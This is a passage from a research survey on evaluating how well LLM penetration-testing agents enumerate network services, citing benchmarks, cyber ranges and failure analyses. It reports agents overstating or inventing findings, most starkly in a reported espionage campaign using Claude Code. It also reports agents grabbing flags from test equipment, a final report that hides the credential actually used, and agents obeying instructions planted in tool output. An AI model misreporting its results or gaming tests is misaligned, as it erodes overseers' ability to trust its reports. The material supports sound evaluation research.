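The clearest sign of missing knowledge comes from a test in which the harness kept the records. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026) ran a local model with 8 billion parameters against Metasploitable 2. Ordinary code parsed an Nmap scan into a record for each service, ranked the services and tracked repeated commands. This code worked well, though the reported success rates imply that the list of services had 21 entries in one run and 17 in the other two, a difference the paper doesn't explain.

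The model made poor use of this record. It matched tools to the wrong services, used options that didn't exist and often proposed the same command in different words after being told it had failed. It completed six of 55 tasks, the same two services in each of three runs. Only verified access counted as completion, so this isn't an enumeration score. The code's ranking alone might have led to both services, but You and colleagues didn't run the code without the model. Still, lost records can't explain why the model chose tools that didn't fit the service, because the prompt named the service. A larger model would probably make this mistake less often, although the Incalmo researchers counted irrelevant commands from larger models too.

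Wang and colleagues compared the two remedies more directly. They gave one copy of Claude Code a searchable database of more than 14,000 security-tool modules and templates, and had another keep its plan in a structured file. Each setup ran three times on 20 targets.

| Setup | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | $1.43 | 12.7 minutes |
| Claude Code with tool database | $0.86 | 11.8 minutes |
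| Claude Code with plan file | $1.11 | 10.6 minutes |
| CHECKMATE | $0.56 | 6.9 minutes |

The database saved more money and the plan file saved more time, but their results overlapped widely, so they don't support one explanation over the other. CHECKMATE did best on both measures. Because it combines prepared knowledge of tools with a record of the target, its lead doesn't show which of the two helped more.

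Agents seem to be limited by knowledge on short tasks and by planning and memory on long ones. Deng and colleagues added parts to their 2026 system one at a time, using GPT-5.2. Better tools and documentation raised its score on 104 short web challenges from 54% to 68%, but it still took over only two of the five machines in GOAD, the Windows practice network. Adding the difficulty-based search raised that to three, and adding stored memory raised it to four. A gain of one machine per part is weak evidence, however, and Li and colleagues argue that looked-up solutions inflated the system's published results.

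Deng and colleagues analyzed 200 failed runs by five earlier systems and attributed only 18% of the failures to forgetting. Another 16% came from committing to one path too soon, 12% from reconnaissance that never ended, and 12% from failing to connect successful steps. Together, these problems of planning and memory accounted for 58% of the failures, and the other 42% came from missing tools, missing knowledge and similar gaps. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025), a comparison of agent designs, also attributes failures to both brittle planning and poor reuse of information between sub-tasks.

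Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in the runs that didn't gain full control of a machine. A run could have more than one cause of failure.

| Agent | Failed runs | Planning error | Forgotten clue | Gave up on a good path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MazeRunner | 17 | 29% | 6% | 24% |
| Claude Code | 20 | 55% | 25% | 30% |
| PentestGPT, new version | 19 | 68% | 21% | 11% |

A choice counted as a planning error only when the agent already had enough clues to choose correctly. For every agent, planning errors were more than twice as common as forgotten clues, so many bad choices came from misjudging information the agent still had. GPT-4o made the same kind of mistake when it persisted with a method after being told that the method had failed. Missing knowledge may also contribute, because a clue is useful only if the model recognizes what it means. For example, Claude Code could miss that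 a web address containing "/node/" and a number suggests the website software Drupal.

MazeRunner handles judgement and memory separately. It stores tasks and clues in a database, and a separate model session reviews each failure and suggests whether to fix the command, gather something missing or switch to another branch. Without the database, its completion rate fell from 73.5% to 58.8%. Without the reviewer, it fell to 51.5%, and token use rose by more than 80%. The researchers ran this comparison only on five machines that the full system had already broken into, which favours the full system. Still, the reviewer's larger effect fits the failure counts. The researchers also note that Kimi K3, a newer model, can sometimes manage without such elaborate planning, although its token use is high and hard to predict.

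None of these experiments scored the choice of probe separately. An evaluator could do so by pausing an agent after its first scan of a network with known services and asking for the next command, then repeating the question with a complete record of earlier findings, with a guide to suitable tools, and with both. The agent had lost track of earlier findings if the record improved its choice, and didn't know which tools to use if the guide did. If it still chose badly with both, the harness should choose the next probe by a fixed rule, such as scanning every TCP port before inspecting any service.

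## Misread, invented and deceptive results

Even a well-chosen probe can lead to a wrong entry in an agent's list of services, because the model may misreport the scanner's output or the target may send false information. Lin and colleagues name agents' higher rate of false positives as one of the main gaps between agents and human testers.

### Five errors and the checks that expose them

An evaluator with the full log can group wrong entries by the check that exposes them. The examples below continue the hypothetical scan of one machine, here given the address 10.0.5.20. The scan found Apache on port 80, an unidentified service on port 8443 and a filtered port 3306.

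| Error | Example | Log check |
|---|---|---|
| Misread output | "MySQL is open on port 3306" | Compare the entry with the scanner's line, which has "filtered" |
| Invented finding | "SNMP is open on UDP port 161" | Search for any command that probed that port |
| Wrong machine | Apache listed under 10.0.5.21 | Compare the address in the entry with those in the command and output |
| Outdated information | Port 80 listed as open after it has closed | Look for later output about the same port |
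| Plausible output taken as proof | "The console on 8443 needs no password", because a request returned a page | Look for evidence chosen in advance, such as a page only an administrator can see |

Misreading output can cause an agent to miss a result as well as distort one. *From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six agents could capture a password sent over Telnet, an old remote-login service without encryption. The paper reports that the models consistently failed to recognize login prompts in the recorded traffic, even when the password was there in plain text. An evaluator can catch such omissions by searching the raw output for every ground-truth entry missing from the agent's report.

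A model also invented findings during a real attack. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to carry out much of an espionage campaign. The model frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It reported login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic gave no error rate. Its examples may also mix several of the errors in the table, since a password that doesn't work could be invented, copied wrongly or out of date, and readers would need the log to tell which.

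*From Assistant to Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that misidentified its target before gathering any evidence of what it was. The agent, EnIGMA running on GPT-4.1, had to exploit a particular CVE in Zabbix, a network-monitoring product. It wrongly stated that the CVE belonged to phpMyAdmin, a database tool, and kept requesting phpMyAdmin pages. An evaluator could detect this error by checking whether any output from the target had named phpMyAdmin.

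Invented commands are easier to catch than invented findings because they usually fail. In tests of *APT-Agent* (2026), a model trying to list SSH user names called a nonexistent module in Metasploit, a widely used attack toolkit. The designers added a list of valid module names and code that replaces an invented name with a close match. The command then runs, but the replacement may be the wrong module, and the code doesn't check what the agent later reports.

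Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, describes a review by five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino. They examined 111 experimental studies published in 2025 or 2026, collected from arXiv, IEEE Xplore and the ACM Digital Library. Agents repeatedly relied on outdated information or attributed information to the wrong machine, account, password, route or session. They also took plausible output as proof that an action had worked, and passed their errors on to other agents and tools. According to the researchers, an outdated picture of the network caused most failed attempts to move from one machine to another. The review covers whole attacks, so it doesn't establish how often agents make these errors while listing services.

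When an agent lists a service under the wrong address, the mistake counts as two errors, a missed service and a false one. *Beyond Automation* found that reports written with a model's help can contain this mistake. An evaluator can normally catch it by comparing addresses. But if the agent reaches a network through another machine, its commands may name that machine instead of the target, so the evaluator also needs a record of the route.

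### Reported and verified successes

Yu and colleagues measured how often an agent's claim of success is correct. They ran PentestGPT, PentestAgent and EnIGMA on 20 tasks, three times per task with each of two models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1. Each task named a CVE and required specific evidence, such as the contents of a particular file. The agents reported success in 132 of the 360 runs, but the researchers confirmed only 69 of these after reading the logs.

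Some of the other 63 claims had a real basis. The researchers also rejected evidence that an agent had obtained through a weakness other than the assigned one, though a tester would still want to know about that weakness. So at most 48% of the claims had no real evidence behind them, and the share is probably lower.

People can disagree about these cases even when they have the complete log. Two of the researchers independently labelled 60 failed runs, and in 82% of them they agreed on whether the agent had misjudged its success. An evaluator can avoid some of this disagreement by requiring exact evidence, such as a port number and the reply from that port.

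The study didn't score lists of services. Agents may make this mistake less often with ports, because a scanner reports whether each one is open. They can make it more easily when identifying the software.

### Failure counts from six agents

Huang and colleagues counted failures on 204 subtasks across 14 practice machines. Three of their agents were single models: GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other three, AutoAttacker, PentestGPT and PenHeal, divide the work among several components that all use GPT-4. In the table, the first two columns of figures cover reconnaissance only, and the other four cover all types of task. "Lost context" means the agent forgot earlier results and so repeated scans or made wrong assumptions.

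| Agent | Recon tasks completed | Human interventions | Misused tools | Syntax errors | Lost context | Stuck in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 4 | 8% | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 7 | 5% | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63% | 4 | 20% | 15% | 15% | 0% |
| AutoAttacker | 75% | 7 | 18% | 15% | 18% | 50% |
| PentestGPT | 100% | 7 | 8% | 3% | 8% | 0% |
| PenHeal | 100% | 0 | 5% | 2% | 3% | 0% |

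A reconnaissance task counted as complete if the agent identified the open ports that led to the attack, so an agent could score 100% and still miss all the other open ports. All the agents except PenHeal also needed human help. The scores for Gemini and AutoAttacker could come from as few as eight tasks each. If so, Gemini failed only three tasks and AutoAttacker only two.

Across all the paper's categories, the failure percentages add up to 75% for PenHeal and 251% for AutoAttacker, so they aren't shares of a single total. They are most useful for showing which problems stood out, such as AutoAttacker's loops. The paper groups invented commands with syntax errors and misused tools, and attributes 57% of that group to unclear prompts. It attributes 68% of the looping problems to prompts with no clear stopping condition, and 22% to components that didn't share information.

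Huang and colleagues then tested five added functions on the three agents with several components. The table gives the share of all subtasks completed at the start and the gain from each function in percentage points.

| | AutoAttacker | PentestGPT | PenHeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 25.9% | 41.2% | 52.1% |
| Memory of earlier results | +12.3 | +13.7 | +4.2 |
| Structured messages between components | +15.6 | +16.2 | +11.8 |
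| Checks before running a tool | +14.1 | +12.9 | +6.6 |
| Replanning after a failure | +27.1 | +11.0 | +20.3 |
| Live monitoring of the network | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |

These gains may be unreliable. In every column, the starting rate and the five gains add up to exactly 100%. That would happen if the researchers had assigned each failed subtask to the one function that fixed it, but separate measurements of each function would be very unlikely to total 100% in all three columns. The starting rates are also hard to reconcile with the paper's results by task type. Averaging the seven types reproduces the overall scores of the three single models, but for PenHeal it gives 73% instead of 52.1%. The researchers may have weighted the tasks differently or overstated the gains.

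The paper doesn't report the gains for reconnaissance separately. PentestGPT and PenHeal had already completed every reconnaissance task, so only AutoAttacker could have improved on that measure.

### Output that the target controls

An agent learns about a network from its responses, which the network's owner can alter. A defender can fake banners or set up honeypots, decoy machines that record what intruders do or waste their time, like the ones that stalled scanners in the simulation by Örsdemir and colleagues. Log checks don't catch an agent that mistakes a decoy for a real system, because the output is genuine and the agent has copied it correctly. To catch this error, the evaluator has to know which services are fake.

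*Rouxii* (2026) examined several agent systems built for attacks and found no explicit step for deciding whether a service is genuine. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which agents followed instructions planted in a tool's output. It also cites others in which agents kept acting on false evidence even after identifying the trap, so suspicion alone may not help much.

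*Perry* (2025) measured the effect of decoys on an attacking agent that ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without decoys, the agent stole the target data in two of ten trials. It failed in all 30 trials with decoys, which covered three arrangements, and spent 88% to 92% of its commands on the decoys. The lower success rate could be due to chance, since both successes would fall in the ten trials without decoys about 6% of the time even if decoys had no effect. The share of commands spent on decoys is better evidence that the agent didn't avoid them, although it also depends on how many decoys there were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also now an old model.

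Decoys also work on people. *Rouxii* cites research in which deception cut a human attacker's chance of identifying a real weakness by about 22% on average. It also cites an experiment with 130 professional testers in which those merely told that deception might be present made less progress and put in more effort. A prompt that warns an agent about decoys could similarly hinder the agent if it begins to reject real services.

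None of these experiments measured how often an agent copies a false banner into its report. An evaluator could measure it by changing the version text on some test services and counting how many false versions the agent reports as fact. An entry such as "banner reads Apache 2.4.52, version unconfirmed" should count as correct.

### Decoys run by language models

Cowrie, an established honeypot, imitates a Linux terminal with fixed replies. A language model can make up a reply to any command, which may be more convincing but is harder to keep consistent. *ReconPotBench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared Cowrie with 23 model setups on 1,032 test cases. Each case contains three related commands that an intruder might type after logging in to a Linux machine, about its network, then its software, then its hardware. An intruder would run these commands at a later stage than scanning from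 outside, but they cover some of the same information, including open ports and service versions.

A GPT model graded each reply for realism by comparing it with output from a real machine. It also judged whether details such as addresses and ports stayed consistent across the three replies, and how useful the replies would be to an intruder. The table compares Cowrie with the three highest-ranked models.

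| Decoy | Realistic replies | Consistent cases | Usefulness (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowrie | 17% | 45% | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 11% | 3.24 |
| GPT-5.1 | 30% | 15% | 2.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30% | 16% | 2.94 |

No model setup was consistent in more than 21% of cases, so an agent might detect such a decoy by asking about the same port or address in several ways and comparing the replies. Questions about service versions might work best. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was consistent in 8% of those cases, compared with 18% of cases about open ports and 30% of cases that matched network connections to programs.

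The benchmark scores the decoys and doesn't test whether agents notice the contradictions. Wang and colleagues fixed all the commands in advance, so a later command could query a network interface that had never appeared in the decoy's output. This may produce more contradictions than a real session would. The study also gives no consistency score for a real machine. If the grader sometimes finds contradictions in genuine output, an agent that used the same test would reject real services.

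Two people checked 416 of the cases and agreed with the grader about consistency in 97% of them. But the sample came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was rarely consistent, so a grader that called every case inconsistent would also have matched their judgments most of the time.

### Repeating a probe

If a false result is temporary, repeating the probe can correct it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ATOBench* by placing a proxy between the agent and a deliberately vulnerable online shop. The proxy altered some of the shop's replies to hide a real weakness. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ran in Claude Code. Each model completed 15 pairs of runs for each of three weaknesses, and in one run of each pair the proxy changed nothing. A run counted as a success only if the agent obtained real evidence of the weakness and reported it with support from the log.

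| What the proxy hid | When it did so | Success, replies unaltered | Success, replies altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password data in a login token | First login only | 84.0% | 58.7% |
| Access to another customer's basket | First two requests | 45.3% | 40.0% |
| Proof of a database flaw | Every request it recognized | 44.0% | 0.0% |

When the proxy kept hiding the database flaw, the agents did more work without benefit. The median increase was 14 actions per run, along with nine more repeated actions. In 19 of the 75 altered runs, the agent tried a different kind of check, but none of these recovered the proof, even though the researchers had confirmed beforehand that one route to it remained open. Doubling the time limit in a separate set of 18 pairs didn't help either.

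A single false reply could also mislead an agent. The proxy altered the login token only once, and logging in again would have revealed the missing data, but GPT-5.5's success rate on that task still fell by 53 percentage points.

These tests hid weaknesses in a web application, so they don't measure how agents handle false banners or port scans, but the same reasoning probably applies there. Repeating a scan can correct for a lost packet, but not for a firewall or decoy that always sends the same reply. A different kind of probe, or the same probe from another part of the network, has a better chance of exposing the error.

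### Separate verifiers and cited output

Both the San Bernardino reviewers and Yu and colleagues recommend a check, independent of the model that carried out an action, on whether the action succeeded. Neither group tested a system built this way.

*Beyond Automation* gives some evidence that rereading the log helps, even when the same model does it. One tester asked the model to review its report, and it found inconsistencies, ran the test again and corrected the details. Two others asked about missing results, and the model found several in its records that it had left out. When a fourth tester failed to reproduce a reported result, the model corrected its test and its report. A person prompted all four checks, so an agent working alone might not have made them.

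A verifier that reads only the log can catch copying errors, but a decoy can still mislead it because the log contains the same false evidence the agent received. Having the verifier send its own probes is safer. For TCP ports, a short script can do this without a language model by connecting to every address and port on the agent's list and comparing the replies with the entries. The script would catch most invented, misfiled and outdated ports with little compute. It wouldn't find services that the agent had missed, and checking silent UDP services would require more specific requests.

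Findings are easier to check when the agent must cite the raw tool output for each one. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) explains that a statement about a tool's output can be wrong because the agent never ran the tool, the tool returned something else, or the agent described the result wrongly. With a citation, a program can check for the first two automatically. The harness must keep its own copy of the output and compare the citation with it, because a model that invents a finding can also invent a quotation.

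In the earlier example, a network had 40 services and an agent reported 34, of which 30 were real. Of the four false entries, two might be invented, one might be a real service listed under the wrong address, and one might come from a decoy. Checking the citations would then remove the two invented entries and allow the evaluator to correct the address, raising precision from 88% to 97% and recall from 75% to 78%. The decoy would remain on the list because its citation is genuine.

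The citation rule would have made little difference in ATOBench's login-token test. In 44 of the 45 altered runs where the agent obtained the evidence, it wrote a properly supported report. Most failures occurred because the agent never obtained the evidence. The rule could lower recall if an agent left out real services because it couldn't find the right line to cite. An evaluator should therefore measure recall and precision with and without the rule.

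## What full attack simulations show about enumeration

Most of the stage-by-stage results so far come from models that newer ones have surpassed. Evaluators test the strongest models mainly on whole attacks in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines built for attack and defence exercises. These tests show only the minimum that an agent enumerated. An agent that reaches a late step must have found the machines and services its route depended on, but it may have missed all the others.

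### Reaching the goal with 6 of 20 hosts

Suppose a company network has 20 machines with 50 open ports between them, and the goal is to copy a file from a database server. Agent A scans the subnet it starts in and finds five machines. One is a web server that stores a password, and the same password works on the database server in the next subnet. Agent A copies the file and stops. Agent B scans every subnet but never notices the password.

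| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | Yes | No |
| Host recall | 6 of 20 (30%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Port recall | 16 of 50 (32%) | 48 of 50 (96%) |

An end-to-end test gives Agent A full marks and Agent B none, although a client who wanted a list of everything on the network would much prefer Agent B's work. Agent B's failure hides its good enumeration, much as error masking hides good exploitation. Agent A's approach made sense under the test's scoring, since scanning the other subnets would have used up its budget and earned no marks.

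Agent A's route needed only two of the 20 machines. Without the log, someone who knew the route and the result could conclude only that the agent had found at least two machines, a host recall of at least 10%.

### The AI Security Institute's ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four subnets. The planned attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the steps run from initial reconnaissance to full network takeover. The agent starts with a connection to the network but, according to the technology news site The Decoder, no credentials. It therefore begins with reconnaissance from inside the network, and probably has to do more in each new subnet.

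Later figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and from CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens.

| Model | Results published | Runs that completed the range | Average steps completed |
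|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 0 of 10 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Strongest US models | July 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

Every run that completed the range passed the reconnaissance steps. Most of the others probably did too, since even GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps and reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. But an average can include runs that stalled at the start, so these figures don't show exactly how many runs passed.

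They do give a rough idea of where the unsuccessful runs stopped. The first version of Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps over ten runs. Its three full runs account for 96 of those, so the other seven stopped after about 18 steps on average. The same calculation gives about 15 steps for Kimi K3's nine incomplete runs. It gives about 22 for the strongest US models, assuming the two completion counts and the average of 28.5 describe the same 20 runs.

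Stopping at step 22 suggests that basic scanning is no longer the main obstacle, but an agent can stall there because it missed a service much earlier or didn't explore a new subnet. AISI cautions that progress charts alone don't show whether a model lacked the skill for a particular step or couldn't sustain a long plan.

The range is also an easy place to enumerate. It has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so an agent can scan all 20 machines any number of times. With so few machines, the agent is unlikely to run into the time limits that Örsdemir and colleagues found in their simulation of 1,000 machines.

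AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's office-network sections. The newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved AISI's hardest range so far in every completed run, without human help and with their cyber safeguards disabled. The range has stronger security controls than earlier ones and no planted route. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, although The Decoder had earlier reported that Sol had the best result on The Last Ones.

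The two Astra models therefore no longer have a typical stopping point, at least in the runs that finished. Their success is also better evidence of discovery than success on The Last Ones, because nobody had placed a route for them to find.

The evaluator knows which machines a successful agent had to discover if the range has a single planted route. Without one, two successful runs may have used different machines, and the evaluator would need the logs to tell which.

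### System cards and outside evaluators

Developers also report range tests in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. In *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) criticize Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards for not fully disclosing the harness, targets, weaknesses or test procedure. They also say that OpenAI's harness often gives the model a lot of information about the target, such as service versions. Readers therefore need to see the prompt before treating a range score as evidence that the model discovered such information itself.

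Outside evaluators' success rates can be equally hard to interpret. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category. The percentages don't show how much of the improvement came from better discovery.

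### 300 servers and no hints

Luo and colleagues designed their own test to give the agent as little help as possible. They chose 30 known vulnerabilities that let an attacker run commands on a server, and built ten servers around each one. Half of the 300 servers also ran one secure service, and the other half ran three. The agent received the server's address, its own address and an instruction to gain command access. It could use Nmap, WhatWeb (which identifies web software) and Metasploit, and had a limit of about 40 minutes or 40 steps.

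The researchers tested 19 models released between June 2024 and December 2025. Each model had three attempts at each server and needed to succeed only once.

| Model | One secure service | Three secure services |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (best) | 69.3% | 68.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.0% | 66.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (worst) | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Average of all 19 | 38.9% | 36.2% |

The results count only the best of three attempts, so a single run would succeed less often. Stronger models now exist, and they would probably do better, since success correlated closely with general ability among the 14 tested models that had scores on a general benchmark.

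The two extra services lowered the average by less than three percentage points. Luo and colleagues conclude that capable models can generally enumerate the services and pick out the vulnerable one. The scores are better evidence of picking out the vulnerable service than of enumerating the services, because a successful agent needed to find only one service in four. The test also did not involve host discovery, since the agent started with the address.

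Two of the published logs come from servers with four services, but the Nmap output in each shows only three, even though in one case the agent scanned every TCP port. The researchers may have shortened the output, or a service may have failed to start or to respond to the scan. The agent gained access both times, so both runs counted as successes despite the missing service.

### What the failed runs missed

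The failures are more informative about scanning. Luo and colleagues attribute 46% of them to inadequate tools and 42% to tool misuse. Tool misuse includes both incomplete port scans and badly chosen or configured attacks, which the paper doesn't count separately.

In one failed run, the server had a secure SSH service on port 22 and a vulnerable Redis database on port 6379. A default Nmap scan found only SSH. The model treated this result as complete and spent its time attacking SSH. The paper attributes the miss to Nmap covering only ports 0 to 1024 by default, but another log in the paper shows a default scan finding port 8888. Nmap's default scan covers 1,000 ports, and 6379 evidently isn't one of them.

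When a default scan found no services on low-numbered ports, the models often then scanned every port. So finding one ordinary service made them less likely to look for others. A fixed full scan like CHECKMATE's would prevent this.

In other failures, the agent found the right port but couldn't identify the software. WhatWeb reported one target as a generic PHP application on Apache and missed its framework, ThinkPHP. The agent kept probing until time ran out.

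Some runs failed despite good enumeration. In many cases the tools had identified every service on the server, but the agent kept attacking the secure ones. In others, the agent kept scanning after it had enough information to attack. Luo and colleagues count this as excessive probing, which is fair when the goal is access. If the goal were a complete list, some of the extra scanning might have been useful.

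### AgentCyberRange

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on larger networks. Its eight ranges have 156 internal machines, of which only 43 are on an attack path. The other 113 make the search realistic. An agent could therefore take over every machine on the attack paths with a host recall of 28%. In one range, three of 18 machines would be enough. In practice an agent will usually find more, because it can't tell in advance which machines are on an attack path.

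The agents began with only the address of an entry point and had up to 500 steps and two hours. The best, GPT-5.5 running in the coding agent Codex, completed an average of 31.7% of the tasks over three attempts, and 43.9% in at least one of the three. The other five agents averaged between 5.7% and 15.0%. Agents got credit only for taking control of machines, so finding a machine they couldn't enter didn't count.

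One experiment comes close to testing host discovery by giving the agents a map of the internal network, including the subnets and machines within reach. The map was of limited benefit to several agents, which suggests that finding machines was not their main obstacle. They still had to work out which machines were vulnerable and how to reach them. When GPT-5.5 was also given specific vulnerabilities and other hints, its score rose to 46.3%.

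Reconnaissance and exploitation made up the largest shares of the agents' logged actions. In one range, GPT-5.5 fingerprinted the exposed services, ruled out several and broke in through a reporting application. It moved from there to a machine in the second subnet and scanned the third subnet from that machine, so a single scan at the start couldn't have covered all three.

The agents also spent many steps on machines with nothing to exploit, and they repeatedly set off honeypots. Liu and colleagues see the wasted steps as poor prioritization. Someone compiling an inventory would want the agent to examine those machines too, though perhaps not for as long.

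### Finding pages inside an application

In a separate set of AgentCyberRange tasks, the agent receives the address of a web application and looks for vulnerabilities. It does not have to discover hosts or ports, but it does have to find the application's pages. The 15 applications contain 110 vulnerabilities, and GPT-5.5 found an average of 16.1% of them per attempt.

Liu and colleagues say the agents failed mainly because they explored too little. The agents tended to stay on the first pages and the common routes. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. Deeper vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, but telling the agents which pages were vulnerable raised success rates by as much as 21.8 percentage points, which supports the researchers' explanation.

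Results varied between attempts. GPT-5.5 found 31 distinct vulnerabilities over three attempts, nearly twice its average for a single attempt, but found only 17 of them more than once. It was also the only agent that made noticeable use of a tool for finding hidden pages.

Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, scored ten models on partial progress through ten capture-the-flag challenges. The best model completed 35% of the checkpoints on average, and the models did worst on tasks that needed unusual kinds of discovery or adaptation over a long period.

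### ProjectDiscovery's comparison

In *Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Koyalwar works for ProjectDiscovery, which sells scanning tools and has its own testing agent, Neo, so the company has a commercial interest in how people judge such agents. The study compares general-purpose models on 54 web applications from Argus, a public benchmark, with no source code or hints in the prompt. Four open-weight models solved 52 of the targets between them, and a group of Anthropic models up to Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48. Koyalwar considers that difference too small to mean anything, because changes to the harness affected the results more.

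Koyalwar read the logs of the failures, which also numbered 54, and classified only one as a failure of discovery. In 46, the agent had already attacked the right weakness but couldn't finish the attack. One agent read the correct machine name in a configuration file and then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong machine.

The two studies probably disagree because their targets differ. A challenge with one flag usually has one intended weakness, and an agent may be able to guess where it is. Liu and colleagues used full applications with up to 16 known vulnerabilities each, some of them several steps into a workflow, and counted each one an agent missed. An agent that finds only an application's easiest vulnerability solves an Argus challenge but may miss most of those in AgentCyberRange.

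The logs support this. In most successful runs, the model guessed the type of weakness from the look of a page instead of exploring the site systematically. Koyalwar found that guessing almost always worked and was cheaper and faster. Because it guessed, a successful agent may also have left much of the site unexplored.

About half of the successful runs did not follow the intended solution, and several took the flag from the test equipment. That equipment looks like one more service on another port to an agent scanning from inside the test network. Evaluators scoring enumeration should either block access to it or include it in the ground truth. Otherwise, correctly reporting the equipment lowers an agent's precision score.

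In one run, the agent had a database attack working by turn 6. At turn 11 it found an exposed credential and used that to capture the flag instead. Its final report described an ordinary solution and omitted the credential, an important finding, but the run still earned full marks.

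## Agents compared with scripted tools

An agent that completes a cyber range must have found some machines and services, but a script might have found the same ones sooner and without the cost of running a model. An evaluator has to run both on the same network to find out.

### A fair comparison

The agent and the script should start from the same machine with the same permissions, have the same time limit and be scored against the same ground truth. Permissions matter because some Nmap scans need administrator rights, and a scanner that can log in to its targets can find much more than one that can't. The time limit should include time spent waiting for the model to respond.

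The script should also be one an expert would use. A default Nmap scan is too weak a baseline because it skips most TCP ports and all UDP ports. An expert would more likely scan every TCP port, check the common UDP ports, fingerprint the services on open ports and run a suitable follow-up tool on each service. AutoRecon, a free program, automates roughly this sequence. Nessus and OpenVAS also test services for known weaknesses, as does Nuclei, which uses a library of request templates.

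Poor settings can make a good tool look bad. Happe and Cito give the example of ZAP, a free web application scanner whose automatic "baseline" mode stops after one minute by default. They consider this too short for sufficient coverage and recommend publishing enough of the configuration for others to repeat the run.

It also helps to test the agent with the script's results in hand. In this invented example, the network has 40 services.

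| Setup | Services found | Total time | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script alone | 34 | 20 minutes | $0 |
| Agent alone | 35 | 60 minutes | $4 |
| Script, then agent | 37 | 45 minutes | $2 |

The third setup shows that the agent can add three services for $2 and 25 extra minutes. If the evaluator ran only the first two setups, the agent would seem to add one service for $4 and 40 extra minutes.

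### Few direct comparisons

There appears to be no published study that scores an agent's list of services alongside one from a plain Nmap pipeline, AutoRecon, Nessus, OpenVAS or Nuclei. Of the 18 attack prototypes that Happe and Cito reviewed, only two had a baseline of conventional tools. Both baselines used ZAP and Metasploit, neither of which is mainly meant for listing the services on a network.

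The simulation by Örsdemir and colleagues includes a scripted planner, but the planner scans one machine at a time, which no expert would do on a network of 1,000 machines.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a script. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, propose a measure of how far a system's actions depend on what it finds:

α = I(P; O) / H(P)

P is the sequence of commands in a run, and O is the sequence of observations. H(P) measures how much the commands vary between runs, and I(P; O) measures how much of that variation the observations explain. A pipeline that always runs the same scans in the same order scores 0, and a system whose observations fully determine its commands scores 1.

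An evaluator can estimate α from logs by comparing repeated runs on one network with runs on different networks. Suppose an agent uses four plans equally often across many networks, so H(P) is 2 bits. If its runs on any one network split evenly between two plans, 1 bit of uncertainty remains once the network is known. The network therefore accounts for 1 of the 2 bits, and α is 0.5.

The measure α identifies a rigid pipeline but doesn't separate agents from good scripts. AutoRecon chooses its follow-up tools by fixed rules based on the services it finds, so it would score close to 1 without a model. An agent that varied its commands at random would score lower. A high α therefore doesn't show that a system needs a model or that it chooses its probes well.

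### Incalmo and its 40 networks

The most informative comparison so far is *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, built MHBench, a benchmark of 40 emulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. They designed ten by hand, including one with two vulnerable web servers and 48 databases, modelled on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. A program generated the other 30, each with two to four subnets, and checked that every target was reachable. The attacker has to steal data or take control of key machines.

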